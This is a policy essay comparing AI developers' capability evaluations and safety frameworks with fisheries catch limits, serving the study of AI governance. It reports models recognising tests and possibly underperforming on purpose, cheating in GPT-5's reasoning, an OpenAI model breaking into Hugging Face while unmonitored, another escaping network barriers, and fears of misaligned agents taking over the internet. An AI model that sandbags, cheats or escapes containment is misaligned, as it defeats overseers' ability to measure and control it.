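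The company went from below the threshold to meeting it in less than four months, between the July models and this determination. That is less time than passed between its February and August reports. Part of the change was real progress and part was a new way of judging, but the published evidence is too thin to show how much each contributed.

### Why a score can be too low

Weak elicitation is the simplest reason for a model to score below its ability. Suppose a model solves each hard problem in one attempt out of five. A tester who allows one attempt per problem will record a success rate of about 20 per cent. A user who can make ten attempts and recognise a correct answer will succeed at least once 89 per cent of the time, if the attempts are independent. Better software around the model or more time to work can widen the gap. People who would misuse a model have months to find out what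 helps, whereas testers often have days or weeks before a release.

Developers know more than outsiders about how to get the best performance from their own models, so when METR tested GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made it more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. Such answers are useful, but an outside test that relies on them still depends partly on the developer's word.

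Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. For a random pair of one test transcript and one real one, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Those models are now old, and Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

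A model that recognises a test might simply try harder, as students usually do in exams. The danger is that it might do worse on purpose, for instance because it has learned that high scores on dangerous tasks lead developers to restrict it. METR checked GPT-5 for this by having another AI system read its written reasoning, and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely. This check works only while a model's written reasoning shows what it is doing.

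If more capable models are better at spotting tests and hiding what they can do, the error in evaluations will grow as models approach a threshold. Edgar and colleagues found a similar pattern in fisheries, where assessments were most inflated for stocks that had collapsed. Nobody has shown that this happens in AI evaluations, but it would be unwise to assume that an error measured on weak models will stay the same size on strong ones, or that a buffer that was wide enough last year is still wide enough.

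A more ordinary error is testing the wrong model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on METR's findings, thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration was clear only when the models the company was using internally were included. Some dangers, such as automated research, don't depend on a public release, so the margin that matters for them is that of the best model inside the company.

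### A margin in months

People need to know how long they have before a model reaches a threshold, and METR's *time horizon* makes it possible to convert the gap between score and threshold into time. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes 50% of the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR needed such a scale because each benchmark saturates too quickly to track progress for long. METR combined several sets of tasks, which take a person anywhere from one second to eight hours, and graded them all by human time.

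Because the horizon grows by doubling, the time left is

months left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ measured horizon).

Suppose a danger threshold lies at eight times a model's measured horizon, or three doublings away. In 2025 METR reported that horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the model would reach the threshold in about 21 months. In November 2026 METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would shorten this to 10.8 months. The same eightfold margin would last about half as long.

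If the test understates the model's ability by half, its true horizon is twice the measured one, and one of the three doublings has already happened.

| Doubling time | Test is accurate | Test understates ability by half |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 14 months |
| 3.6 months | 10.8 months | 7.2 months |

If the model reaches the threshold at 7.2 months, a company that reviews its models every six months has time for only one review before then. At that review, the true horizon would be at 79 per cent of the threshold, with 1.2 months to go. But the test would show half of that, about 40 per cent, which would not look alarming. The reviewers would calculate that they had 4.8 months left and would probably schedule the next review for month 12, almost five months after the model had passed the threshold.

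The invented error is plausible. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours. METR thought the upper limit probably reflected a shortage of test data more than the model's ability. But if the true horizon had been 20 hours, a threshold at eight times the measured horizon would have been less than one doubling away, or about 3.4 months at the recent pace.

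The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, but that time may keep shrinking if AI is speeding up research. If each doubling took a fifth less time than the one before, three doublings would take 8.8 months instead of 10.8, even if the test were accurate. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study. If an obstacle did appear, the margin would last longer than the table suggests.

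### Tests that exaggerate the danger

Evaluations can also overstate what a model can do, and some people think this is the more common error. Test tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while much real work has neither. Second Thoughts reports, for example, that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. Anyone who had set a threshold on that benchmark would have issued a warning years too soon.

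METR accepts the point about its own estimate. Infobae reports that METR warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and so may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

The required success rate also makes a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 could complete nearly five-hour tasks half the time, but only 27-minute tasks four times in five. The first figure is almost eleven times the second, or 3.4 doublings, which would take about a year at 3.6 months each. So a threat that requires a model to get every step right may be a year or more further off than the usual time horizon implies, while one that lets an attacker keep trying may not be.

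Cheating also inflates scores. METR's review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating, and a tester who missed them would have credited the model with abilities it had not shown. Staff can overrate a model as easily as they can underrate it. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR treated this as very weak evidence, as it had the reassuring survey in May, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

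These errors do not cancel those in the previous sections, because they apply to different tests and threats. A test that overstates a model's abilities is safer for ruling out danger. If a model fails even with tidy tasks and generous grading, it is very unlikely to manage the real task, and the margin is probably genuine. Once the model starts to pass, however, the developer has to slow down, pay for safeguards against a danger that may not exist, or argue that passing is no longer the sign of danger it was meant to be. That argument may be correct, but a developer that wanted to release a dangerous model would make the same one.

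## Have AI limits been relaxed because the margins looked large?

AI limits have sometimes been relaxed because the margins looked large, but less often than the record of deposit insurance would suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI have checked their models less closely while the models looked weak. But they rewrote their thresholds, and the promises attached to them, mainly as models came close to those thresholds. In the same periods, they often strengthened their actual safeguards.

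The table puts the same four questions to ten episodes.

| Episode | What evaluations showed | What changed | Reason given | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Models below the thresholds | Looser: full tests every six months instead of three; no fixed buffer | Rushed tests were worse; nobody could predict a buffer reliably | Staff had missed a deadline |
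| OpenAI, April 2025 | No model able to cause severe harm, but some getting close | Looser: shorter tests; safeguards may drop if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | More frequent releases; rivals can undo the benefit of safeguards | Competition |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unclear whether a model had reached the biological threshold | Tighter: stronger safeguards. Slightly looser: a narrower security standard | Precaution; a better match to the threat | The safeguards were affordable |
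| OpenAI, December 2025 | New models might pose "high" risk | Tighter: planning on the assumption that they would | Precaution | Its framework already called for early preparation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Models close to some thresholds | Looser: no unconditional promise to hold back. Tighter: regular risk reports | Rivals, unclear thresholds, slow governments | The next safeguards would cost far more |
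| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | Models perhaps a significant help with new weapons; research speeding up | Looser: narrower thresholds for both dangers | A closer fit to the danger | The old weapons wording might have applied |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Staff underestimated a model | Not checked: no monitoring during a test | The underestimate | The cost of monitoring |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Astra, a new model, perhaps at the critical level for cyberattacks | Tighter: training paused, more monitoring; new framework begun | Astra's abilities and a break-in by another model | A senator's threat |
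| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra below the company's alignment standard | Tighter: release held back | More time needed | Recent security failures |
| Anthropic's chief executive, September 2026 | AI progress speeding up | Call for the industry to slow down | Safety work could not keep up | A joint slowdown would cost Anthropic less than slowing alone |

### Six months instead of three

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, relied on "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, it would need a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic's models at the time were under ASL-2.

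The policy also guarded against a model becoming dangerous between tests. It required full testing at least every three months and a sixfold buffer below the threshold, measured in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. A fourfold increase in effective compute also triggered a new test, so a model with a sixfold buffer would be tested again while it was still a factor of 1.5 short of the threshold.

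In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits its latest tests had been three days late, a delay it says gave staff time to do them better. In one field, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because they had no way to predict it with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting a model try several times and keeping its best answer. The company judged that all these lapses posed "minimal risk".

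Anthropic cited the apparent margin more openly when it withdrew a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on another model's answers. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic withdrew the promise because these models "have not yet reached potentially harmful Capability Thresholds".

Most of this was reasonable. An outsider who copies a harmless model gains little that is dangerous, and one careful test may reveal more than two hurried ones. The reassurance about elicitation is weaker, because if tests underestimate a model's ability, their results are poor evidence that the error was harmless.

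The longer interval also became riskier as progress sped up. When time horizons doubled every seven months, they grew by about 80 per cent in six months, but at the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, they more than triple in the same period. Anthropic's current policy calls for risk reports every three to six months, as well as the system cards it publishes with new models.

### Faster tests, and a model nobody watched

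OpenAI (2023) wrote in its first framework, published that December, that it was becoming "even more careful" as its systems approached artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most kinds of work). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised that April, acknowledged that the company had until then relied on its models' limitations for confidence that they were safe to release. The company now believed it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

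That same month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI explained in the new framework that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It also gave less priority to safety drills and more to continuous attempts to break the safeguards.

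A shorter test can be just as good if software does in an afternoon what used to take staff a fortnight. But testers also need time to learn how to get the best out of an unfamiliar model, and that is hard to automate. A company may be reluctant to spend the time because the model looks harmless, or because a rival is about to release its own. The reports don't show which reason mattered more at OpenAI.

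An incident in July 2026 is better evidence. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had a monitoring system but was not running it on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed this to the company having underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

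OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that monitoring had concentrated on the work the company thought riskiest. So the company watched the models and runs that worried it and left out one that did not, although it was under the same commercial pressure in both cases. This episode comes closer than any other to showing that an apparent margin weakened a check.

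Strictly speaking, OpenAI had not relaxed anything, because its monitoring had never covered every run. Pachocki's explanation is also convenient, since admitting that OpenAI misjudged a model sounds better than admitting that it wanted to save money. But monitoring any model costs money, so cost alone does not explain why OpenAI left this one out.

### The end of the pledge to pause

Before 2026 Anthropic had publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under version 3 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, that commitment is no longer unconditional.

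A large safety margin seems unlikely to have been Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge, because its evaluations at the time did not show one. Two weeks earlier, the company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automated research then in force, but that ruling out this level of capability with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". In biology, its models were capable enough to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

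Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its post announcing the change. It could often tell that a model was near a threshold but not whether the model had crossed it, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And the safeguards planned for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build alone. On this last point, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND calls the strictest of its security standards for AI models "currently not possible".

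According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Iceland could make the same argument about mackerel, since other countries' boats would catch most of the fish it left in the sea. If rivals really would carry on, the argument holds whatever the size of the margin.

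Anthropic replaced the promise with conditional ones. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will at least match their protections, delaying if necessary to do so. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to weaken protections would be greatest. Anthropic could still pause in that situation and says it would strongly consider it.

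The policy also states that the dilemma of pausing while others raced ahead "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. The company was also under political pressure. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that on the day of the announcement, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its restrictions on military use. Those restrictions belong to a different policy, so the timing may be a coincidence.

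Ten months earlier, OpenAI had added a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

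These conditions make the clause fairly narrow, but it could still lead companies to weaken their safeguards one after another. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 80 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 90 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with the same clause, also starting at 99 per cent, could then cite OpenAI's lower level and drop to 91. The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent this, but each company would judge for itself whether it had met that requirement. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced how it would handle Astra.

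### Moving the threshold

Anthropic revised two of its thresholds in the months before the August 2026 risk report. The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people trying to make them. Since May it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that, according to the August report, Anthropic's models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the company might have had to say that its models met the threshold.

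Under the new wording, the test is whether a well-funded team could use the model for work, from design through to release, that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. Suppose a model raises such a team's chance of success from 5 to 15 per cent, but the team still has to recruit the specialist. The model has tripled the danger and would plainly count as significant help, but it would not meet the new test because it has not replaced the specialist.

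Anthropic said it changed the threshold to match the danger more closely, and it gained less from the change than it might seem. Crossing the threshold would oblige it to extend its existing biological protections to more uses and to share the most worrying routes to a weapon with governments, but not to withdraw a model. A separate threshold, for helping people with basic training to make known weapons, still uses the phrase "significantly help". But The Next Web also reports that Anthropic loosened actual biology safeguards on a public model this year, not just the wording of a threshold.

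The revisions to the automated-research threshold were more technical. In April Anthropic clarified that "doubling" meant doubling the overall pace of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. If better methods and more computing power together make training nine times as effective each year, doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one and make training 81 times as effective (9 × 9). A company could double its researchers' output without coming close to doubling the pace of progress.

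In July Anthropic decided a harder case: AI would not meet the threshold if it sped up research dramatically but only offset a slowdown from other causes, such as a shortage of chips, leaving the overall pace no faster than before. The company reasoned that the threshold was meant to catch progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. That reading is defensible, though it makes the threshold harder to reach. Four months later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold anyway, so if it had rewritten the threshold to avoid meeting it, the attempt failed.

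### Badly drawn, or just inconvenient?

Developers defend such changes by saying that they wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew enough to write good ones. There is evidence for this. Anthropic's 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and survive on its own. By October 2024 the company thought that this level did not justify the safeguards, and turned it into a checkpoint that would prompt more tests. It describes the original test tasks as placeholders. OpenAI removed the risk labels "low" and "medium" in 2025 because they had played no part in its decisions.

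Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy to upset people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he grants that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

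Critics answer that a commitment must bind when it is inconvenient. While models are weak, a promise to stop at a certain capability level requires no sacrifice, so keeping it is little evidence that the company will stop when its models reach that level. People who relied on the promise were relying on what Anthropic would do once stopping became difficult. On this view, the small print is a weak defence, because a promise that can be withdrawn as soon as it becomes hard to keep does little to limit what the company does.

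The direction of Anthropic's revisions gives the critics some support. In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI that could advance AI research, and in March 2025 one for models that could help state weapons programmes. No model was about to reach these thresholds, so adding them barely constrained the company. In 2026 it narrowed thresholds that its models were approaching. If inexperience were the only problem, the company would probably also have found some thresholds too lenient and tightened them as its models came near.

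But a company learns most about a threshold when it has to decide whether a real model has crossed it. Some late revisions are therefore made in good faith, and an outsider who sees only the old and new wording cannot easily tell which. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal", the writer thezvi notes that the definitions have become more specific, which is an improvement if the detail makes them easier to check.

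GovAI, an AI governance research centre, judged in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. But it worried that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a catastrophic risk in 2025. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that it would handle the problem through other policies. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, replied that a company needs to track risks "long before they become problems".

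### When companies tightened

Anthropic's clearest act of caution came in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 safeguards even though it could not settle whether its models had passed the biological threshold. These safeguards include stronger protection against theft and classifiers, which are models that screen users' questions and the AI's answers. The company says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that the whole standard proved feasible at a reasonable cost.

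Even in this case, Anthropic weakened the written standard. A revision that month excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier version had excluded only those working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The change was minor, but Anthropic made it just as the standard was about to become burdensome.

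OpenAI also prepared before it was sure, announcing in December 2025 that it would plan as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). Under its framework, work on safeguards was already supposed to begin once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, so this was close to a planned adjustment.

The larger test came with Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Further tests removed most of the doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known software flaws. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 newer flaws, during which the model found and used two previously unknown ones. Experts watched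 it break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the host computer.

OpenAI's framework required the company to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI instead paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and continued smaller work under stricter controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it formally rated Astra as Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

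Whether this followed the framework is open to interpretation. OpenAI had new safeguards in place by the time it made the formal finding, so it can argue that the duty to halt no longer applied. But OpenAI decides when a model has reached Critical, and therefore when that duty begins. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it in August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023.

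The pause was still a real burden. The new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it watches, and OpenAI now requires it for all tool-using training and evaluations of its more capable models. The pause also had causes other than OpenAI's abilities tests. The Hugging Face break-in had just shown that containment could fail, and TechSpot notes that the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down.

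However, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

Good results on Astra did not carry over to later models. Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56 per cent of attempts. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But on 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get past OpenAI's network barriers and reach the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

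Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back and says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The delay was short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, but OpenAI gave up the planned release without an order from an outside regulator.

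### Too weak to be worth a pause

Some people have cited the weakness of AI models as an argument against restrictions in general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for the industry to slow down but defends having thought that a pause "made little sense" in 2023. He argues that models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. In his view, studying how to align them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, so he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time.

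Amodei may be right about alignment research, which needs capable models to study. But a pause could have allowed time for work that doesn't depend on the models, such as writing laws or building secure data centres. Anthropic itself complains that government action has been slow. If institutions need several years to prepare, it is best to start while the models are still weak.

Amodei changed his mind for reasons consistent with a shrinking margin. AI progress had become much faster since the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents might attempt. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group that was just as misaligned could take over the entire internet. He also proposed that companies slow down together, which he said they could do without losing their commercial advantage. He committed Anthropic to act alone in admitting outside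 evaluators, but not in slowing down. In a policy statement, OpenAI likewise backs international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop.

A similar argument began in October, when David Robinson, who had led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework, resigned from the company. He argued that the companies were not nearly careful enough. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the criticism substantive and said that practices that had worked for the models of 2025 were no longer sufficient. thezvi, who collected these responses, disputes that the old system was good until now. He thinks the safety culture Robinson wanted was already needed six months earlier.

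In Washington, the case against restrictions seems to have been more about growth. Anthropic describes a policy environment that put competitiveness first, and The Indian Express reports that the Trump administration has tried to curb the states' power to regulate AI. A government that fears falling behind its rivals has reason to avoid restrictions even if it believes the danger is close.

### Far from the threshold, or close to it?

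In the simplest version of the fisheries pattern, people relax a limit while the danger looks distant and tighten it as the danger approaches. AI companies might instead leave their thresholds alone while models are far from reaching them, because the thresholds don't yet restrict them, and revise the thresholds when the restrictions are about to take effect. The record partly fits both explanations, because companies treated checks, safeguards and written promises differently.

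| | While models looked far from danger | As models came close |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Anthropic tested less often (2024); OpenAI left a model unmonitored (2026) | Anthropic began risk reports; OpenAI extended its monitoring |
| Safeguards and releases | Few safeguards required | ASL-3 safeguards; Astra's training paused; GPT-6.1 Astra held back |
| Thresholds and promises | Anthropic added new thresholds, but softened one on autonomy | Anthropic ended its pledge and narrowed two thresholds |

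The top two rows seem to fit the fisheries pattern, but most of the last row supports the alternative. Governments' handling of mackerel in 2026 was similarly mixed. They cut the catch sharply, but by less than scientists advised.

The burden of complying may explain this mixed record better than the distance from the limit. Companies accepted manageable safeguards, such as ASL-3 or a two-week pause in training. Anthropic gave up its promise where the next step might have required security that nobody knows how to build, or an open-ended halt while rivals continued. The new weapons threshold fits this explanation less well, since meeting the old one would probably have been a relatively small burden for the company.

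The record is biased towards the alternative because a company that rewrites its framework publishes the new text, whereas one that carelessly tests a weak-looking model usually leaves no public trace. People learned that OpenAI had not monitored the escaped model only through the model's break-in at another company. There may be many more cases in which a company lightly checked a model that was far from a threshold, no harm followed, and nobody outside heard about it.

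AI also lacks the comparison between good and bad readings that made the fisheries evidence useful, because the abilities of the best models have only gone up. So by the later episodes, models were closer to danger, competition was fiercer and companies had more experience of their own rules. Ten episodes, nearly all from two companies, are not enough to separate those causes.

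## What keeps a limit enforced when the margin looks large?

Fishery managers have spent decades devising rules to keep limits strict while fish look plentiful, and AI companies are now proposing similar rules. Most of these rules make limits harder to loosen, but few help when the measurement is wrong. The AI rules also still depend largely on what companies choose to do.

### A formula with a floor

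The simplest harvest control rule gives the fleet a fixed share of the stock. A more careful rule sets a target share, lowers it when the stock falls below a trigger level, and stops fishing when the stock reaches a floor.

Take the invented stock with a danger point of 100,000 tonnes. Suppose that the target is 20 per cent, the trigger 200,000 tonnes and the floor 100,000. Between the floor and the trigger, the fleet may take

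share = 20% × (estimated stock − floor) ÷ (trigger − floor).

When the stock is estimated at 250,000 tonnes, the quota is 20 per cent of that, or 50,000 tonnes. If the estimate falls by 40 per cent, to 150,000 tonnes, the share drops to 10 per cent and the quota falls by 70 per cent, to 15,000 tonnes. At 120,000 tonnes, the quota is only 4,800. The council that manages groundfish off the American west coast uses a rule of this type for many species. It starts to reduce the share when a stock falls below 40 per cent of its unfished size, and would stop fishing at 10 per cent.

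Under such a rule, anyone who thinks strictness is wasteful can act on that view only by breaking an agreed formula in public. The rule also makes cuts easier, because nobody has to win the argument for a cut in the year when it would cost boat owners money.

Governments can still apply only the parts of a rule they like. For mackerel in 2026, four governments used the sloping formula but left out the safeguard for stocks below the danger point. Some rules also limit how much a quota may change in a year, to help fleets plan. If a quota can fall by no more than 15 per cent a year, halving it takes five years.

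### Paying for uncertainty

The formula above treats the estimate as correct. American councils add a buffer by choosing P*, the risk of overfishing they will accept, which federal guidelines cap at 50 per cent. If errors in the estimate follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then

permitted catch = estimated overfishing limit × e^(zσ),

where σ measures how widely the errors spread and z is the point on the bell curve that corresponds to P*. For a P* of 40 per cent, z is −0.253. With σ at 0.36 and an estimated limit of 50,000 tonnes, the permitted catch is about 45,600. If the data are poorer and σ is 0.72, it drops to about 41,700.

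The buffer therefore reduces the fleet's catch every year, even when the estimate is right, by 9 per cent in the first case and 17 per cent in the second. In return, it prevents managers from treating a favourable but uncertain estimate as certain.

But the buffer is much too small to cover the error in the earlier example, where the stock was really 130,000 tonnes. The true overfishing limit was then 26,000 tonnes, and a catch of 45,600 exceeds it by 75 per cent. To reduce the catch to 26,000, the council would have had to choose a P* of about 3.5 per cent, which few fleets would accept for long. A better remedy is to base σ on the errors found in past assessments rather than on the model's own estimate of uncertainty.

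### Trying a rule on simulated fish

Fisheries scientists can find such weaknesses before a rule takes effect through *management strategy evaluation*. They simulate a fish stock whose true size they know, apply the rule to a deliberately wrong estimate each year, and let a simulated fleet catch whatever the rule permits.

A small version is easy to work out. Suppose that the sea can support 500,000 tonnes of the invented fish, and that the stock grows each year by

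0.4 × stock × (1 − stock ÷ 500,000).

The stock then grows fastest at 250,000 tonnes, where the fleet can take 50,000 tonnes a year indefinitely. The table shows where the stock and yearly catch settle under three rules, first with a correct assessment and then with one that always reports twice the true stock.

| Rule | Stock and catch, correct assessment (tonnes) | Stock and catch, assessment twice too high (tonnes) |
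|---|---|---|
| Always take 20% | 250,000; 50,000 | Falls towards zero |
| Trigger at 200,000, floor at 100,000 | 250,000; 50,000 | 91,000; 30,000 |
| Trigger at 300,000, floor at 100,000 | 278,000; 49,000 | 125,000; 37,500 |

Under the fixed share, a stock that starts at 250,000 tonnes falls below the danger point within seven years. The middle rule keeps the stock from disappearing but lets it settle below the danger point. Raising the trigger keeps it above. If the assessment was right all along, the higher trigger reduces the catch by only about 1 per cent. This trade-off would be hard to find by arguing about the rule in a meeting. Real tests also include random variation, bad years for young fish and false catch reports.

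The International Whaling Commission's scientists pioneered the method, testing rules against surveys that overcounted whales and against wrong catch histories. The commission accepted the winning rule in 1994, but it kept its ban on commercial whaling and has never used the rule to set a commercial catch. Southern bluefin tuna is better evidence. The countries that fish it adopted a tested rule in 2011, when the spawning stock was at around 5 per cent of its unfished level, and the stock has since risen above 20 per cent. They had also cut the catch before adopting the rule, so the recovery isn't all due to the rule.

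Unlike the other devices, simulation addresses the case where an indicator wrongly shows a comfortable margin, but it protects only against errors that someone thought to include. AI frameworks have not publicly included anything comparable, though a company could easily test whether its review schedule would catch a model whose scores reflected only half its true ability.

### Caps that councils cannot exceed

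In the United States, a 2006 amendment bars regional fishery councils from setting annual catch limits above the level their scientific committees recommend. Such a cap stops the people under the most pressure to raise a limit from raising it beyond that level. EU law let ministers exceed the scientific advice, and they did so for nearly half of the 2020 limits.

A cap based on scientists' recommendations doesn't correct a mistaken one. New England fleets, for example, overfished while mostly staying within their targets. Such a cap also gives those who want more fish a reason to pressure the scientists instead. A legislature can also write the wrong rule into law, as Congress did when it forbade the FDIC to charge well-run banks premiums while its insurance fund was full.

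A fixed cap, like the one on the combined Bering Sea catch, is less affected by mistaken assessments because a high estimate can't raise it. But it also keeps boats from catching more in years when they safely could.

### Inspecting by the calendar

The food inspectors' due dates kept good results from reducing checks, and an agency can do the same without treating every business alike. In the earlier example of 1,000 businesses, the number of offenders rose from 200 to 300 while inspections fell. If the agency had reserved 100 visits a year for randomly chosen businesses, inspectors would have found about 20 offenders at first and about 30 later. Such a count typically varies by about 4 through chance, so one year at the higher count would have raised suspicion, and two years would have been fairly convincing evidence of a rise.

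This maintains the number of checks but does little to improve them. Inspectors may still hurry, or find what their employer wants them to find. Economists led by Esther Duflo studied the second problem with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors. For about half of the factories in the experiment, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show what random assignment would achieve alone.

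### Evaluators inside the company

AI developers mostly choose their own assessors. Amodei proposed a partial remedy in September 2026, committing Anthropic to admit outside evaluators with "employee-like access". They would report incidents and examine the company's training process as well as its finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, OpenAI later made the same commitment.

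The proposal addresses checks that lapse without anyone outside noticing. An evaluator working inside OpenAI in July might have asked why nobody was monitoring the model that later broke into Hugging Face.

Critics say METR, the first organisation to do this work at Anthropic, lacks both the independence and the authority to check the company. Anthropic decides what METR may see and publish, and METR has no legal power to stop a training run. thezvi thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because even a well-intentioned company has intellectual property to protect.

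One reply is that METR was free to disclose the cuts to its November review, so Anthropic could withhold the details but couldn't conceal that it had done so. Another is that METR's opinion seems to have some influence, since Anthropic changed its own assessment within days, though it may have been about to do so anyway.

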